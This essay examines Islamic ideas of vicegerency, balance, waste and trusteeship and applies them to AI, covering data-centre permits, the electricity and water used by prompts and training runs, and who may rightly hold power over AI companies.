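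The Tunisian scholar Abd al-Majid al-Najjar's short book *The Vicegerency of Man* is a useful check on the view of vicegerents as builders. Sabet's (2003) review of the same title describes the book's subject as the relationship between reason and revelation, with service to God's will as the ultimate purpose of human life. If that is the purpose, development can only be a means to it, and a vicegerent has to ask what each project is for.

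Jalil, Siren and Hassan (2025) apply the duty to build to AI in a Malaysian study, *Pembangunan Insan dan AI*. They derive nine principles from nine Quranic verses that contain khalifah or one of its plurals. The principle of building without causing corruption comes from 7:74, where Salih reminds Thamud of their castles on the plains and the houses they carve from the mountains. They describe the khalifah in this verse as a builder of technological progress. They also call the use of AI a trust from God, so that each person, organisation or government using it is responsible for its effects on society and the environment.

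Verse 7:74 supports the condition better than the task. Salih mentions Thamud's building as one of God's favours, but the only instructions he gives are to remember those favours and not to do damage. God later destroyed Thamud for rejecting him. In 30:9, using a verb from the same root as imarah, God says that earlier nations built up the earth more than Muhammad's opponents had, and they came to a bad end too, so impressive construction evidently doesn't prove that a people has done what God wanted.

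Jalil and colleagues come close to saying this themselves when they warn of *istidraj*, worldly success that God gives to people who are drifting away from Him. The success makes them prouder until He punishes them. A national AI industry could be a complete commercial success and still be an example of *istidraj*.

In her Arab News opinion piece, Mona Hamdy, who teaches applied ethics at Harvard, shares the builders' optimism. She expects AI to bring a "Platinum Islamic Age", founded on a Saudi-backed AI charter and driven by initiatives such as Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company. She reminds readers that the first word God revealed to Muhammad was "Read!" and that Muslims once ran great observatories and libraries. She never mentions khalifah or vicegerency, though she wants people to measure progress by "stewardship" as well as by speed and scale. Her article therefore shows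 the appeal of the builders' hopes but does not argue that God's deputies have to build AI.

A better argument for building AI starts from need. Many people live where the harvest often fails or the nearest doctor is a day's walk away. If an AI system could help find a malaria drug or tell a farmer when to sow, not building it would leave part of the earth harder to live in than it has to be. A builder can add that many of those who ask the world to slow down already have roads, clinics and reliable electricity.

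### From Nasr's lectures to *Al-Mizan*

The modern history of the caretaker interpretation begins with the Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr, who lectured on the spiritual causes of the environmental crisis at the University of Chicago in 1966. *Genealogy of Islamic Environmental Ethics and its Theoretical Features* (Chubachi, 2023) describes him as a pioneer in connecting Islam with environmental problems. The Muslim 500's *The Rebirth of Islamic Environmentalism* (2025) dates Friends of the Earth to 1969, Greenpeace to 1971 and the United Nations Environment Programme to 1972, all after Nasr's lectures.

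Nasr argued that modern people damage nature because they no longer see anything sacred in it. In a later book, he described the khalifah as the earth's custodian and protector, who has dominion only while he remains faithful to what he is, a being created in the form of God (quoted in Murad 2016, *Vicegerency and Nature*).

In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed the ecological crisis on the Christian belief that God made nature for human use, and other critics soon extended the charge to Islam. Al-Sehlawi, in *Revisiting Khilāfah (Stewardship) in the Age of Environmentalism*, finds that Muslims first revived khilafah in response to the crisis and that the idea then became prominent in the debate over who was to blame. This history helps to explain why so many people adopted the caretaker reading so quickly, without much argument about what the verses say, though it doesn't make that reading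 wrong.

An official statement of the caretaker view appeared in 1983, when the International Union for Conservation of Nature and Saudi Arabia's environmental agency published *Islamic Principles for the Conservation of the Natural Environment*, written by four scholars. The paper describes humans as managers of the earth who do not own it. They may benefit from it but must leave it in good order for later generations. The paper counts using and developing nature, as well as contemplating and caring for it, among their proper relations with it, so the khalifah it describes is still partly a builder.

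Fazlun Khalid, who founded the Islamic Foundation for Ecology and Environmental Sciences in Birmingham, summarised Islamic environmental teaching in four principles: the unity of God, the natural state in which He created things, balance, and khalifah, which he translated as responsibility. Around 2000 his foundation held workshops for fishermen around Misali, an island off Tanzania, some of whom were using dynamite. The organisers reported that fishermen gave it up after studying what the Quran says about creation, although official bans had achieved little. This is a small case reported by the people who ran the project, but writers on AI have yet to offer even this much evidence that appeals to khalifah change behaviour.

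In August 2015 scholars and activists, including Khalid, issued the Islamic Declaration on Global Climate Change in Istanbul. The declaration says that God selected human beings to be caretakers or stewards (khalifah) of the earth, and that humans have caused enough corruption to endanger life as we know it. On this basis, it calls on rich countries and oil producers to phase out their greenhouse gas emissions by the middle of the century at the latest, and on businesses to commit to running entirely on renewable energy.

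*Al-Mizan: A Covenant for the Earth* (Llewellyn and Khalid, 2024) translates khilafah as "responsibility on the earth" in a section heading. It was launched in Nairobi on 27 February 2024, after consultation with some 300 Islamic institutions and international partners (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2024). It holds that God created nothing in vain and that every creature "has rights on us", including a right to our care and compassion. It attributes the environmental crisis to people's habit of putting economic growth ahead of care for the earth, and calls on rich nations to consume significantly less.

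Llewellyn and Khalid also doubt that replacing petrol cars with cleaner ones will be enough, and they endorse a proposed treaty to phase out fossil fuel production. Other passages, quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, urge Islamic countries and corporations "to transition swiftly from fossil fuels". But Llewellyn and Khalid also endorse the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for people in poverty, so they accept at least part of the builders' argument from need.

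In the 1983 document, the khalifah may develop nature within limits, but by 2024 the role includes questioning growth itself. This interpretation changed as the climate did, while the Quran stayed the same. *Islam and Environmental Ethics* (Gada, 2024) treats conservation as a religious obligation, and many Muslims would agree. But deriving a target such as complete reliance on renewable energy takes more than the word khalifah. It also requires climate science and a judgment about who should bear the cost. The later documents are therefore more useful than the earlier ones for judging an AI company's electricity supply, but easier for a devout Muslim to dispute.

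### Does God use the earth?

Lazhar argues against the builders that a deputy acts on his superior's behalf. God doesn't mine copper, eat crops or profit from land, so a person who does these things cannot be doing them for Him. An ambassador, for example, represents the king when she negotiates a treaty but not when she buys herself a house. *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* also cites 51:56, where God says that He created jinn and human beings to worship Him, so using the earth's resources cannot be the main purpose of human life.

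Those who see vicegerents as builders can reply to Lazhar's objection by distinguishing building from using. In the Quran, God raises the sky, spreads out the earth and brings dead land to life with rain. A farmer who irrigates a desert does something a little like this, and Abduh and Rida had already claimed that God works through plant breeders. The farmer also eats what he grows, but a deputy may live off the estate he manages even though eating is not his job. The objection therefore counts heavily against exploitation and much less against making barren places habitable. A company would have trouble claiming to act for God if it used AI to sell more advertising, but it would have a better case if it used AI to develop crops for dry soil.

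Lazhar also applies his objection to the view of vicegerents as caretakers, so supporters of that view cannot simply adopt it. He argues that the earth and its laws exist at God's command and do not need human work, so neither caring for the earth nor dominating it is a vicegerent's task.

In Lazhar's own theory, people keep the balance of soul, society and nature for God and must repair any damage to it, but they do not create it. Everything else in the universe already submits to God, a state Lazhar calls "cosmic Islam", and people join it through worship and by following revelation. He relies partly on the opening of chapter 55 of the Quran, where God sets up the balance and tells people not to transgress it.

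This seems to conflict with his objection to the caretakers. If the earth needs no human work, it is hard to see why its balance needs a deputy. The best answer is probably that people can upset the balance, for example by logging a forest, so the deputy's work is mostly to restrain them and repair the damage. But a duty not to do damage doesn't make someone a deputy, since a guest has the same duty toward the owner's house. The verses about balance support Lazhar's list of duties, but he still needs 2:30 to show that anyone performs them on God's behalf.

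The main attraction of Lazhar's theory for AI is its breadth. Most environmental writers would ask where a chatbot's electricity comes from, while Lazhar's readers would also have to ask whether the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier and leaves workers dependent on a few employers. The theory's weakness is that "balance" can support opposite conclusions. A district with one doctor for thirty thousand people is also out of balance, and because the deputy must repair deficiencies, a builder could use Lazhar's own definition to argue for a medical AI system there.

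### A mini-god in charge of nature

Some critics think the caretaker reading shares the builder reading's worst mistake, placing human beings above the rest of creation. Sarra Tlili, a scholar of Arabic and Islamic studies at the University of Florida, argues in *An Excerpt from Animals in the Qur'an* (2015), taken from her 2012 book, that a creature's standing with God depends on its devotion and not on its species. She says that "God's vicegerent" has become the overwhelmingly common reading of khalifah only in the last century and a half. One translator, Rashad Khalifa, rendered the word in Qur'an 2:30 as "a temporary God". Tlili thinks many Muslims would reject that phrase but accept the role it describes.

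In *Animals in the Qur'an* (2015), a LastProphet.info interview, Tlili says that when earlier Muslims spoke of a representative of God, they generally meant a prophet or a caliph with authority over other people. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the role expanded to include all human beings, or at least all Muslims, with animals and plants as their subjects. She finds this worse than the older idea. A viceroy stands below his master and above everyone else, which makes him "akin to a mini-god", and the Quran treats giving God partners as the gravest sin. She also asks why a just God would choose a creature He calls "most unjust" as His representative.

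Her practical questions are harder to answer. She asks whether people, if they represent God among the animals, should decide which ones live, whether they owe anything to wild animals, and how creation managed before people existed. *Epistemic Vicegerency in Islamic Eco-Ethics* (2025), a conference paper abstract, supports her here. It finds that classical commentators who extended the role to everyone gave little detail on how an ordinary person should perform it.

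Tlili's own view still gives people many duties. In 6:38 God says that the animals and birds "are communities like you", and she wants Muslims to treat them as fellow believers. In the interview on LastProphet.info she describes rules by which classical jurists protected animals, none of which requires a steward acting in God's name. When a sheep swallowed a precious stone, Shafi'i jurists forbade or discouraged killing it to retrieve the stone, even if people would eat the meat. Owners were not to overload a pack animal or load it for a trivial reason, and they could take milk only after the young had drunk their fill.

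She is less convincing when she connects the modern rise in human status with Muslims' worsening treatment of nature. She claims only a correlation, and factories, cars and cheap meat, which arrived in the same period, could also explain the change. In *Eco-Relational Khalifah*, Afif and Setiawan similarly argue that modern commentators' idea of the khalifah makes people dominators of other creatures. It is easier to show that a commentator wrote this way than that his readers treated animals worse as a result.

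Defenders of vicegerency often answer that it puts God at the centre, not human beings. Rakhmat (2022) sets out the disagreement in *Islamic Ecotheology*. Kaveh Afrasiabi holds that Islamic humanism and Western secular humanism have the same human-centred core, which he wants Muslims to dismantle. A. M. Rizvi replies that in Islam a thing's value comes from God's will, not from human preferences or anything in the thing itself. That is a good reply to the charge that Muslims may treat a river as worthless unless somebody needs it, but it doesn't answer Tlili, who agrees that everything depends on God and asks why human beings alone should then represent Him.

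Rakhmat also retells a fable by the Brethren of Purity, a group of tenth-century philosophers in Iraq. The animals take humanity to court before the king of the jinn. They complain that after God made Adam His vicegerent, Adam's descendants took their land and forced them to haul, plough and turn mills. The humans quote verses about the usefulness of cattle to prove that they are masters. The animals reply that these verses describe God's kindness to people and do not permit cruelty. The humans win in the end, but largely because there are prophets and saints among them, which suggests that ordinary people have not earned their high position.

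Nasr and Murad (2025) similarly write in *Salient Features of an Islamic Framework for Environmental Sustainability* that only someone who is "utterly" a servant of God can truly be a khalifah. They blame environmental damage on people who want to be khalifahs without being servants. In their view, each creature has rights because God gave it reality, and the khalifah must respect those rights when he uses the creature. This largely answers the charge that vicegerency makes the human a mini-god, because a servant with no authority of his own can hardly be God's rival.

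Murad's earlier essay gives a more radical answer, although it does not discuss Tlili. Murad follows the Andalusian mystic Ibn Arabi, for whom the only true vicegerent is the Perfect Human, a person who reflects all of God's names together. Such a person protects the world as a royal seal protects a treasury, which nobody dares to open while the seal is in place. Anyone else may rank below the cattle, as God says of some people in 25:44. So God has not chosen an unjust creature to represent Him, because unjust people are not vicegerents. Murad also explains how creation managed before Adam. Drawing on Jami, a fifteenth-century follower of Ibn Arabi, he says that the human being already existed in the spiritual world and sustained the lower world from there.

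This answer is consistent, but it depends on a mystical theory that many Muslims reject. The theory starts from a saying in which God calls Himself a hidden treasure that loved to be known. Ibn Taymiyyah said that this saying has no known chain of transmission, and Ibn Arabi himself claimed to know it through mystical insight rather than through transmitters. The answer also makes vicegerency almost useless for regulating AI, because hardly any executive would qualify as a vicegerent and one who claimed to would be alarming. *Epistemic Vicegerency in Islamic Eco-Ethics* finds a humbler version in the Turkish scholar Said Nursi (died 1960). For Nursi, a person becomes a khalifah by accepting how needy she is, and she may cultivate a higher worth but should not claim it for herself.

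None of these replies cites a verse in which God appoints human beings to look after nature for Him. Those who see vicegerents as caretakers can still cite verses that forbid people to corrupt the earth or upset its balance, and verses that describe animals as communities. These verses alone could support their conclusions about pollution and cruelty.

### Approving a data centre

Suppose a company asks the government of a dry country for permission to build a very large data centre for training the most capable AI models. It wants to put the centre on scrubland where herders graze their animals in spring, power it with gas turbines and cool it with groundwater.

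A minister who follows the builders would first ask what the centre is for. Training a system that will help the country's hospitals and farms counts as imarah much more clearly than training one for customers abroad who want cheaper advertising. She would also have good classical reasons to check whether the land is really dead, since the herders need it, and to cancel the permit if the company fences the site and waits for its price to rise. Finally, she would ask what damage the centre would do, following the principle that Jalil and colleagues take from 7:74.

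A minister who follows the caretakers would first ask whether anyone needs the centre, and whether a smaller one or an existing one would do. The gas turbines would fail the 2015 declaration's test, and approving them would be hard to reconcile with the treaty that Llewellyn and Khalid endorse. Nasr and Murad might not be satisfied even with solar power. They prefer a carriage on a forest path to an electric car on a motorway, because they think modern machinery increases human power but does great harm to nature and people. A minister who took this seriously would ask whether a country should want such a machine at all, a question that environmental assessments rarely include.

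The two ministers could agree on many conditions for a permit, and Lazhar and Tlili would each add some. Lazhar's theory would require a minister to find out how the finished models affect their users and workers, and what existing damage the company will repair. Tlili's would require her to count the wild animals that drink from the same springs, and to ask whether the purpose is too trivial to justify the burden on them.

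They would still disagree if the company moved to an empty plain, installed solar panels and recycled its water, but used the centre mainly to generate short entertainment videos. Most of the environmental objections would disappear. A builder might approve the plan for the jobs, but Lazhar's theory gives reasons to refuse it, because the videos could harm the balance of the soul.

If the company instead keeps the gas turbines but uses the centre to search for new antibiotics, a builder would probably approve the project and require cleaner power later. A caretaker would tell the company to wait until it has clean power. Patients may die during the delay, but the turbines' emissions would add to droughts and floods that mostly hurt people who had no say in the decision. Neither reading settles how to weigh these harms, and neither does the usual rule that preventing harm comes before securing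 a benefit, since both choices risk harm.

The story that the builders cite is stricter about water than they usually notice. Three verses after 11:61, Salih shows Thamud a she-camel that God has sent them as a sign and tells them to let her feed on God's earth. According to 26:155, she and the people were to drink on different days. They killed her, and God destroyed them. A minister who approves the data centre because God told Thamud to build up the earth should also set aside the herds' share of the groundwater before she promises any to the company.

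## Balance and waste applied to AI's electricity and water

After the minister sets aside the herds' share of the groundwater, the company can still use the rest well or badly. In the Quran, God tells people not to disturb the balance He set up, not to use lawful things to excess and not to squander. These commands bind people whether or not they are God's deputies.

### Balance, excess and squandering

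In Quran 55:7–9, God raises the sky and sets up the *mizan* so that people will not transgress in it, then tells them to weigh fairly and not give short measure. *Mizan* is the everyday Arabic word for a pair of scales, and al-Tabari took it here to mean justice. Environmental writers take it to mean the order of nature, which is plausible because the verses mention the sky just before it and the earth just after. The merchant's duty to give fair measure also applies to AI. A company that publishes how much water its product uses is giving the public a measure, and it should include all the water used.

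*Israf* is excess in the use of something that is itself permitted. In 7:31 God tells people to eat and drink but not to excess. In 6:141 He tells them to eat the fruit of their crops, give what is due on harvest day and avoid israf. Ibn Kathir reports a story that 6:141 was about Thabit ibn Qays, a Companion who picked his dates one day, fed everyone who came and had none left by evening. If the story is right, israf includes excess even for a good purpose.

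*Tabdhir*, or squandering, is spending on what has no proper purpose. God forbids it in 17:26–27, straight after telling people to give relatives, the poor and travellers their due, and calls squanderers the brothers of devils. According to Mujahid, spending even a single *mudd* (roughly two-thirds of a litre) wrongly is squandering, while spending a whole fortune rightly is not.

Israf concerns how much is used, and tabdhir concerns what it is used for. Generating ten drafts of a useful letter when two would do is israf, while generating even one fraudulent email is tabdhir, however little electricity it takes.

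### Sa'd at the river

The best-known text on wasting water is a hadith, *Sunan Ibn Majah 425*, from one of the six main Sunni collections. The Prophet passes a Companion named Sa'd, who is washing for prayer, and asks him about his extravagance. Sa'd asks whether there can be extravagance in ablution. The Prophet answers, "Yes, even if you are on the bank of a flowing river."

Most gradings of this report are unfavourable. *Hadith 427*, an annotated entry for the same report in a later collection, traces the problem to Ibn Lahi'a (died 790), an Egyptian transmitter. He sometimes concealed gaps in his chains of transmission, and here he says only that the report came "from" his source, not that he heard it. Al-Busiri (died 1436) called the report weak, as did the twentieth-century scholar al-Albani, according to *Mishkat al-Masabih 427*. But Muhammad Awwamah, a contemporary specialist, accepts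 it as good.

The rule has better support than this one report. Al-Bukhari and Muslim both record that the Prophet washed for prayer with a single mudd of water. Al-Nawawi (died 1277) wrote that scholars agreed in prohibiting the waste of water even on the seashore. He thought such waste was disliked but not strictly forbidden, though some jurists of his own school held that it was forbidden. For the Hanafi jurist al-Haskafi (died 1677), the ruling depended partly on whose water it was. He ruled that wasting water endowed for ablutions, such as a college's supply, was outright forbidden, and he ranked waste at a river one degree lower.

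The jurists concluded that waste does not depend on scarcity. Most of what Sa'd spilled would have run back into the river, so he deprived nobody. He was at fault because he used more than the washing needed. Operators who cool a data centre by evaporation have less excuse than Sa'd, because the water doesn't run back. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google staff, reports that Google consumes about 80 per cent of the water its data centres withdraw.

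This conclusion is particularly relevant in the Gulf, where cities get much of their drinking water by desalinating seawater. Sa'd could have made the same defence as a company there that might call its supply practically unlimited. The electricity needed for desalination is a fairly weak objection to such a data centre. Modern plants need about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for every thousand litres, and Google's data centres use 1.15 litres of water per kWh on average. At these rates, desalinating the cooling water would add less than half a per cent to the data centre's electricity use. The brine that the plants return to the sea is a stronger objection, and so is al-Haskafi's point about ownership if the government built the plants to supply households.

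### Two applications to AI

Sofia Rehman's Amaliah essay applies these texts to AI most directly. She quotes 7:31 and the river hadith, without mentioning the dispute over the hadith's grading, and asks about "ten idle image generations for a poster nobody asked for".

Her example involves very little water. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity AI uses. It puts a typical image at 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) and about 29 millilitres of water. Ten images would therefore need less than half a mudd, so the poster takes less water than the Prophet's ablution did.

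Sa'd's case shows that a small amount can still be waste, so her point stands. But her heading for this passage, "The Sacrilege of Water", is too strong for an act al-Nawawi considered only disliked. The fault in a poster nobody asked for is also mainly its purpose, so it is closer to tabdhir than to israf.

In their passage on the environment, AbuTaleb and colleagues argue from stewardship and from the preservation of the earth, which they treat as an aim of Islamic ethics. They mention none of the three terms. They think it is unrealistic to disengage from AI completely, but they call for restraint or abstention where the ecological harm outweighs the communal benefits. They want Muslim professionals to push for smaller models, openness about computing and data, and benchmarks for the responsible use of resources.

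Considering israf would add a check for excess to this test. Suppose a hospital uses a very large model to sort its appointment requests when one a fiftieth of the size would do the job equally well. The benefits may still exceed the costs, in which case the hospital passes the test that AbuTaleb and colleagues propose. But it is still using far more than it needs, which is what the Prophet objected to at the river.

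### Checking the figures

AbuTaleb and colleagues say that a standard text prompt consumes 0.24 Wh. The number comes from Elsworth and colleagues, who measured the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025. Their measurement covers chips, supporting hardware, idle machines and building overhead. When they counted only the chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Neither figure includes training, outside networks or the user's device.

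A median is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use, because a few demanding prompts use a disproportionate share. Other companies' products differ too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT without explaining how he got it, and Aczel and colleagues use 0.42 Wh.

The water figures vary more. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, for cooling in the data centre. Aczel and colleagues count the water used to produce the electricity, about 10 litres per kWh on a world average. On that basis the same prompt uses about 2.4 millilitres, roughly nine times as much. Both figures can be accurate, but a company that advertised the lower figure without saying what it left out would be giving short measure in the sense of 55:9.

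Rehman's figures also need care. She cites a 2023 estimate by Li and colleagues that training GPT-3, a 2020 model, took 700,000 litres of fresh water on site, or 5.4 million litres including the water used to generate the electricity. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Aczel and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at around 600 million litres, although OpenAI has never published the model's energy use, on which their estimate depends. Part of the increase comes from a difference in accounting, since their method would give about 13 million litres for GPT-3.

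Rehman also writes that data centres could consume 9.3 trillion litres of water by 2030. That number is the projected water footprint of the electricity used by all data centres, including those that run banks and stream films. Aczel and colleagues expect AI to account for 40 per cent of that electricity by then, which would make its share of the water about 3.7 trillion litres.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, is the usual authority on how much electricity data centres use. It estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, as reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. Aczel and colleagues estimate 448 TWh for 2025 and attribute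 roughly a fifth of it to AI.

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, or about 88 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. This is roughly 0.02 per cent of the 485 TWh total.

| Use | Electricity | Equivalent in median Gemini prompts | Source of the electricity figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 1 | Elsworth and colleagues |
| One typical AI image | 2.9 Wh | 12 | Aczel and colleagues |
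| One long, high-resolution AI video | More than 415 Wh | More than 1,700 | Aczel and colleagues |
| Training GPT-4 | 50–70 GWh | 210–290 billion | Aczel and colleagues, from outside estimates |
| A billion prompts a day for a year | 88 GWh | 365 billion | Calculated from the first row |
| All data centres in 2025 | 485 TWh | About 2,000 trillion | IEA |

Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion text prompts a day. These use 383 GWh a year, less than half a per cent of the electricity they attribute to AI. They think that running finished models takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy, so training doesn't explain the difference. Much of the remaining electricity probably goes to heavier tasks and to AI inside search engines and other large platforms. The IEA says that generating video, working through long chains of reasoning and running AI agents can take hundreds or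 thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

A Muslim who stops asking AI idle text questions may be right to do so, but she will hardly affect the total electricity and water used. She would save far more by giving up one long video.

### From one prompt to the whole build-out

Unlike Sa'd, who could see the water running, someone using a chatbot cannot see the electricity it uses. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the United Nations' press release for the report, points out that product defaults users never see determine much of the energy use. If a search engine writes a long AI answer to every query, even when the user only wanted a link, the people who chose that default bear most of the responsibility for the excess.

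A prompt's purpose is harder to judge than the resources it uses. A prompt that helps someone commit fraud is clearly tabdhir, but a prompt for a silly poem is less clear, since most jurists allow a fair amount of harmless fun. An hour of television uses about as much electricity as 400 median Gemini prompts, so anyone who calls the poem a waste should be at least as worried about watching television. A strict moralist would accept that conclusion, but many people who complain about AI would not.

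A training run is easier to examine because it involves one company and a deliberate decision. The developer can ask beforehand whether a smaller run would do. According to Aczel and colleagues, Meta reportedly used 21 GWh to train a large Llama 3 model in 2024, while OpenAI used 50 to 70 GWh for GPT-4 and 2.5 GWh for its later open model, GPT-OSS-120B. These models differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone wasted power. A failed run doesn't prove waste either. The word tabdhir comes from scattering seed, and a farmer who sows carefully has not squandered his grain if the crop fails.

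The total build-out is the hardest case, because it can grow even if nobody is wasteful at any single step. Google cut the energy for its median prompt by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Yet the world's data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50 per cent more. Aczel and colleagues warn of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper. The total can also grow through duplication, since five companies may each have a good reason to train a model, yet together use five times the electricity one shared model would have needed.

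Mizan (balance) is more useful here than israf (waste), because it concerns how different uses fit together in one place. Whether a region can spare the water depends heavily on scarcity, which had no bearing on whether Sa'd was wasteful. In 2023 data centres took 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity, more than all its urban households. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed its water use ever since.

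Keeping the balance also means choosing between resources. Data centres often use water for cooling because it saves electricity, so a company that switches to air cooling to save water in a dry valley may need more power. Aczel and colleagues calculate that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by about 72 per cent on average, but multiplies its water footprint by more than thirty and its land footprint by a hundred. A minister cannot decide which of these to protect from the command "Do not waste" alone. She also needs to know what the land, the river and the people who depend on them can bear.

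### Does israf set a limit?

Worshippers performing ablution wash each limb up to three times, and further washing is excess. Even so, al-Nawawi reports agreement that the law fixes no quantity of water for ablution. The jurists judged the amount of water by what the task required, and they treated the mudd as a good example to follow, not as a legal maximum.

The same comparison works for many uses of AI. Aczel and colleagues recommend choosing the lightest model and the lowest-energy format that will do the job, which is very close to avoiding israf. The hospital can test the small model on last month's appointment requests and compare the errors. If the two models do equally well, the extra electricity is waste, even if it comes from the hospital's own solar panels. The hospital can reach that conclusion without putting a value on a river. So israf does provide a threshold here, but the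 threshold differs for each task and doesn't show whether the task was worth doing.

Israf gives much less guidance when a task has no end. A company that wants to build the most capable model in the world can always use more electricity, and no amount is clearly enough. That leaves only the question of what the electricity is for. If the company names a medical problem that smaller models have failed to solve, outsiders can examine the claim and ask how large a model the problem needs. If it says only that a rival is building something bigger, its motive is one that God criticises in 102:1–2, where He tells people that competing for more has distracted them until they go to their graves.

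## Power over AI as a trust

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI model are also competing for power over the people whose job applications, medical scans and court papers their systems may one day sort. Muslim scholars discussed power over others mainly in their writing on government, where they treated public office as a trust. Their main text was Quran 4:58, in which God orders people to return trusts to those entitled to them and to judge justly.

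### Authority and the Day of Judgment

Many commentators say God revealed this verse about the key of the Kaaba, Mecca's shrine. In their account, when the Prophet conquered the city in 630, he took the key from Uthman ibn Talha, whose family had long kept it. One of the Prophet's relatives asked for it, but after the revelation the Prophet gave it back to Uthman. The story is relevant to power because nobody in Mecca could have forced him to return it.

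Al-Tabari applied the verse to rulers. He ended his commentary on it by telling those in charge of the Muslims to give back what their people had entrusted to them, meaning mostly money and property (Bori 2016, *One or Two Versions of al-Siyāsa al-sharʿiyya of Ibn Taymiyya?*). Al-Razi made no such direct link between a ruler's duties and his subjects' rights.

In a hadith from *The Book on Government*, part of Muslim's collection, Abu Dharr, a Companion known for his honesty, asks the Prophet for a public post. The Prophet strokes his shoulder, tells him that he is weak and that "authority is a trust", and warns that it will bring humiliation and regret on the Day of Judgment. The Arabic text makes an exception for someone who both took the authority rightfully and carried out its duties. Writers on AI usually ask whether a company is carrying out its duties, but seldom whether it gained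 its power rightfully.

In another well-known hadith, the Prophet says that when trust is lost, people should expect the Hour, the end of the world. Asked how it will be lost, he answers that it happens when command goes to a person who does not deserve it. Whoever makes a bad appointment therefore shares the blame for it.

### Ibn Taymiyyah's two qualifications

Ibn Taymiyyah wrote the most influential account of office as a trust, *al-Siyasa al-shariyya* (roughly, "governance according to religious law"). Earlier writers on government, including al-Mawardi, had relied on Quran 4:59, in which God tells believers to obey Him, the Messenger and those in authority. Ibn Taymiyyah organised his treatise around the preceding verse, 4:58, which he read as setting out the duties of rulers. He took 4:59 to set out what subjects owe in return, though they need not obey an order to disobey God.

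In *al-Siyasa al-shariyya*, Ibn Taymiyyah compares a ruler to an orphan's guardian, the administrator of an endowment and an agent who handles someone's money. In Quran 17:34, God forbids people to deal with an orphan's property except in the way that is best. Ibn Taymiyyah points out that God said "best" rather than "good", so a ruler who appoints an adequate candidate when a better one is available has broken his trust. He also cites a report that such a ruler has betrayed God and His Messenger, but most hadith critics have considered it weak, and some transmitters attributed the words to Umar.

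Rulers, he adds, are God's deputies over His servants and also the people's agents. He denied that God could have a khalifah, because the word implies an absent superior, but the word he uses for deputies here is *nuwwab*. Neither a deputy nor an agent owns what he manages, and in Bori's translation he calls those in authority "agents, representatives and trustees, not owners" of public money.

He was strict about what they may gain from their position. He notes that Umar took half the wealth even of governors nobody suspected of dishonesty, because people had given them good bargains on account of their office. By that standard, the head of an AI company who advises a government on AI and then wins a generous contract from it has a problem even if he never asked for a favour.

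islam.wiki traces Ibn Taymiyyah's two qualifications for office to 28:26, where a young woman advises her father to hire Moses because the best man to hire is strong and trustworthy. What counts as strength depends on the post. A general needs courage, experience and cunning, whereas a judge needs to know what is just and be able to enforce his rulings.

Few people are both strong and trustworthy. Umar reportedly complained to God that the wicked were energetic and the reliable were weak. Ibn Taymiyyah's rule is to choose whoever will be most useful and do the least harm in the particular post. He prefers a strong, brave man who sins to a weak, honest one for commanding an army, but he prefers the honest man for looking after money. He also recommends balancing a ruler's temperament with his deputy's. The gentle Abu Bakr kept the severe general Khalid ibn al-Walid, while the severe Umar replaced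 Khalid with the gentler Abu Ubayda.

For an AI company, the right choice of leader depends on which post the job resembles. People who see AI as a race between nations will want a general, while those who see a powerful model as something dangerous in storage will want a reliable guard. The case for the sinful general is that his sins harm mainly himself while his strength protects everyone. That reasoning fails if the fault is hiding bad test results, because that harms the public. Strength still matters, since an honest executive who doesn't understand her own system cannot keep it safe. But Ibn Taymiyyah gives a board good grounds for choosing a merely competent candidate who doesn't conceal things over a brilliant one who does. The board could also follow Abu Bakr's example and pair a bold chief executive with a cautious head of safety who has real authority.

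### When the whole people hold the trust

Ibn Taymiyyah called rulers the people's agents, but he gave the people no regular way to dismiss them. Modern writers went further. Rashid Rida described the caliph as an "agent of the people", according to New Rambler Review's *The Future of Political Islam?*, though he left much of the power with jurists. Mawdudi then made all believers holders of the khilafah. He starts from 24:55, where God promises those who believe and do good that He will make them successors on earth. According to Inquirer's *Nature of democracy in Islam*, he reasons that God makes this promise to the whole community and not to any family, class or race, so "Every believer is a Caliph of God in his individual capacity". Under this popular vicegerency, officials carry out the caliphate on the people's behalf, and Islam101's *Essential Features of the Islamic Political System*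 adds that an official who loses the people's confidence must leave office.

The political theorist Andrew March traced this idea in his 2019 book *The Caliphate of Man*. In a later roundtable on the book, March calls it an intellectual revolution, in which a people governs itself while also representing God's instructions, and God has appointed no king, priest or scholar between himself and the people. Ovamir Anjum, a historian of Islamic political thought, agrees in the roundtable that the idea was an invention, one that let Muslims move from the historical caliphate to popular sovereignty within a modern state.

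This theory limits the people's authority. Islam (2018) stresses that Mawdudi put God's sovereignty above the people's, and a University of Oxford (2021) talk on March's book summarizes the arrangement as God's law together with consultation of the people. A majority vote alone could not make it permissible to use AI to spy on a minority.

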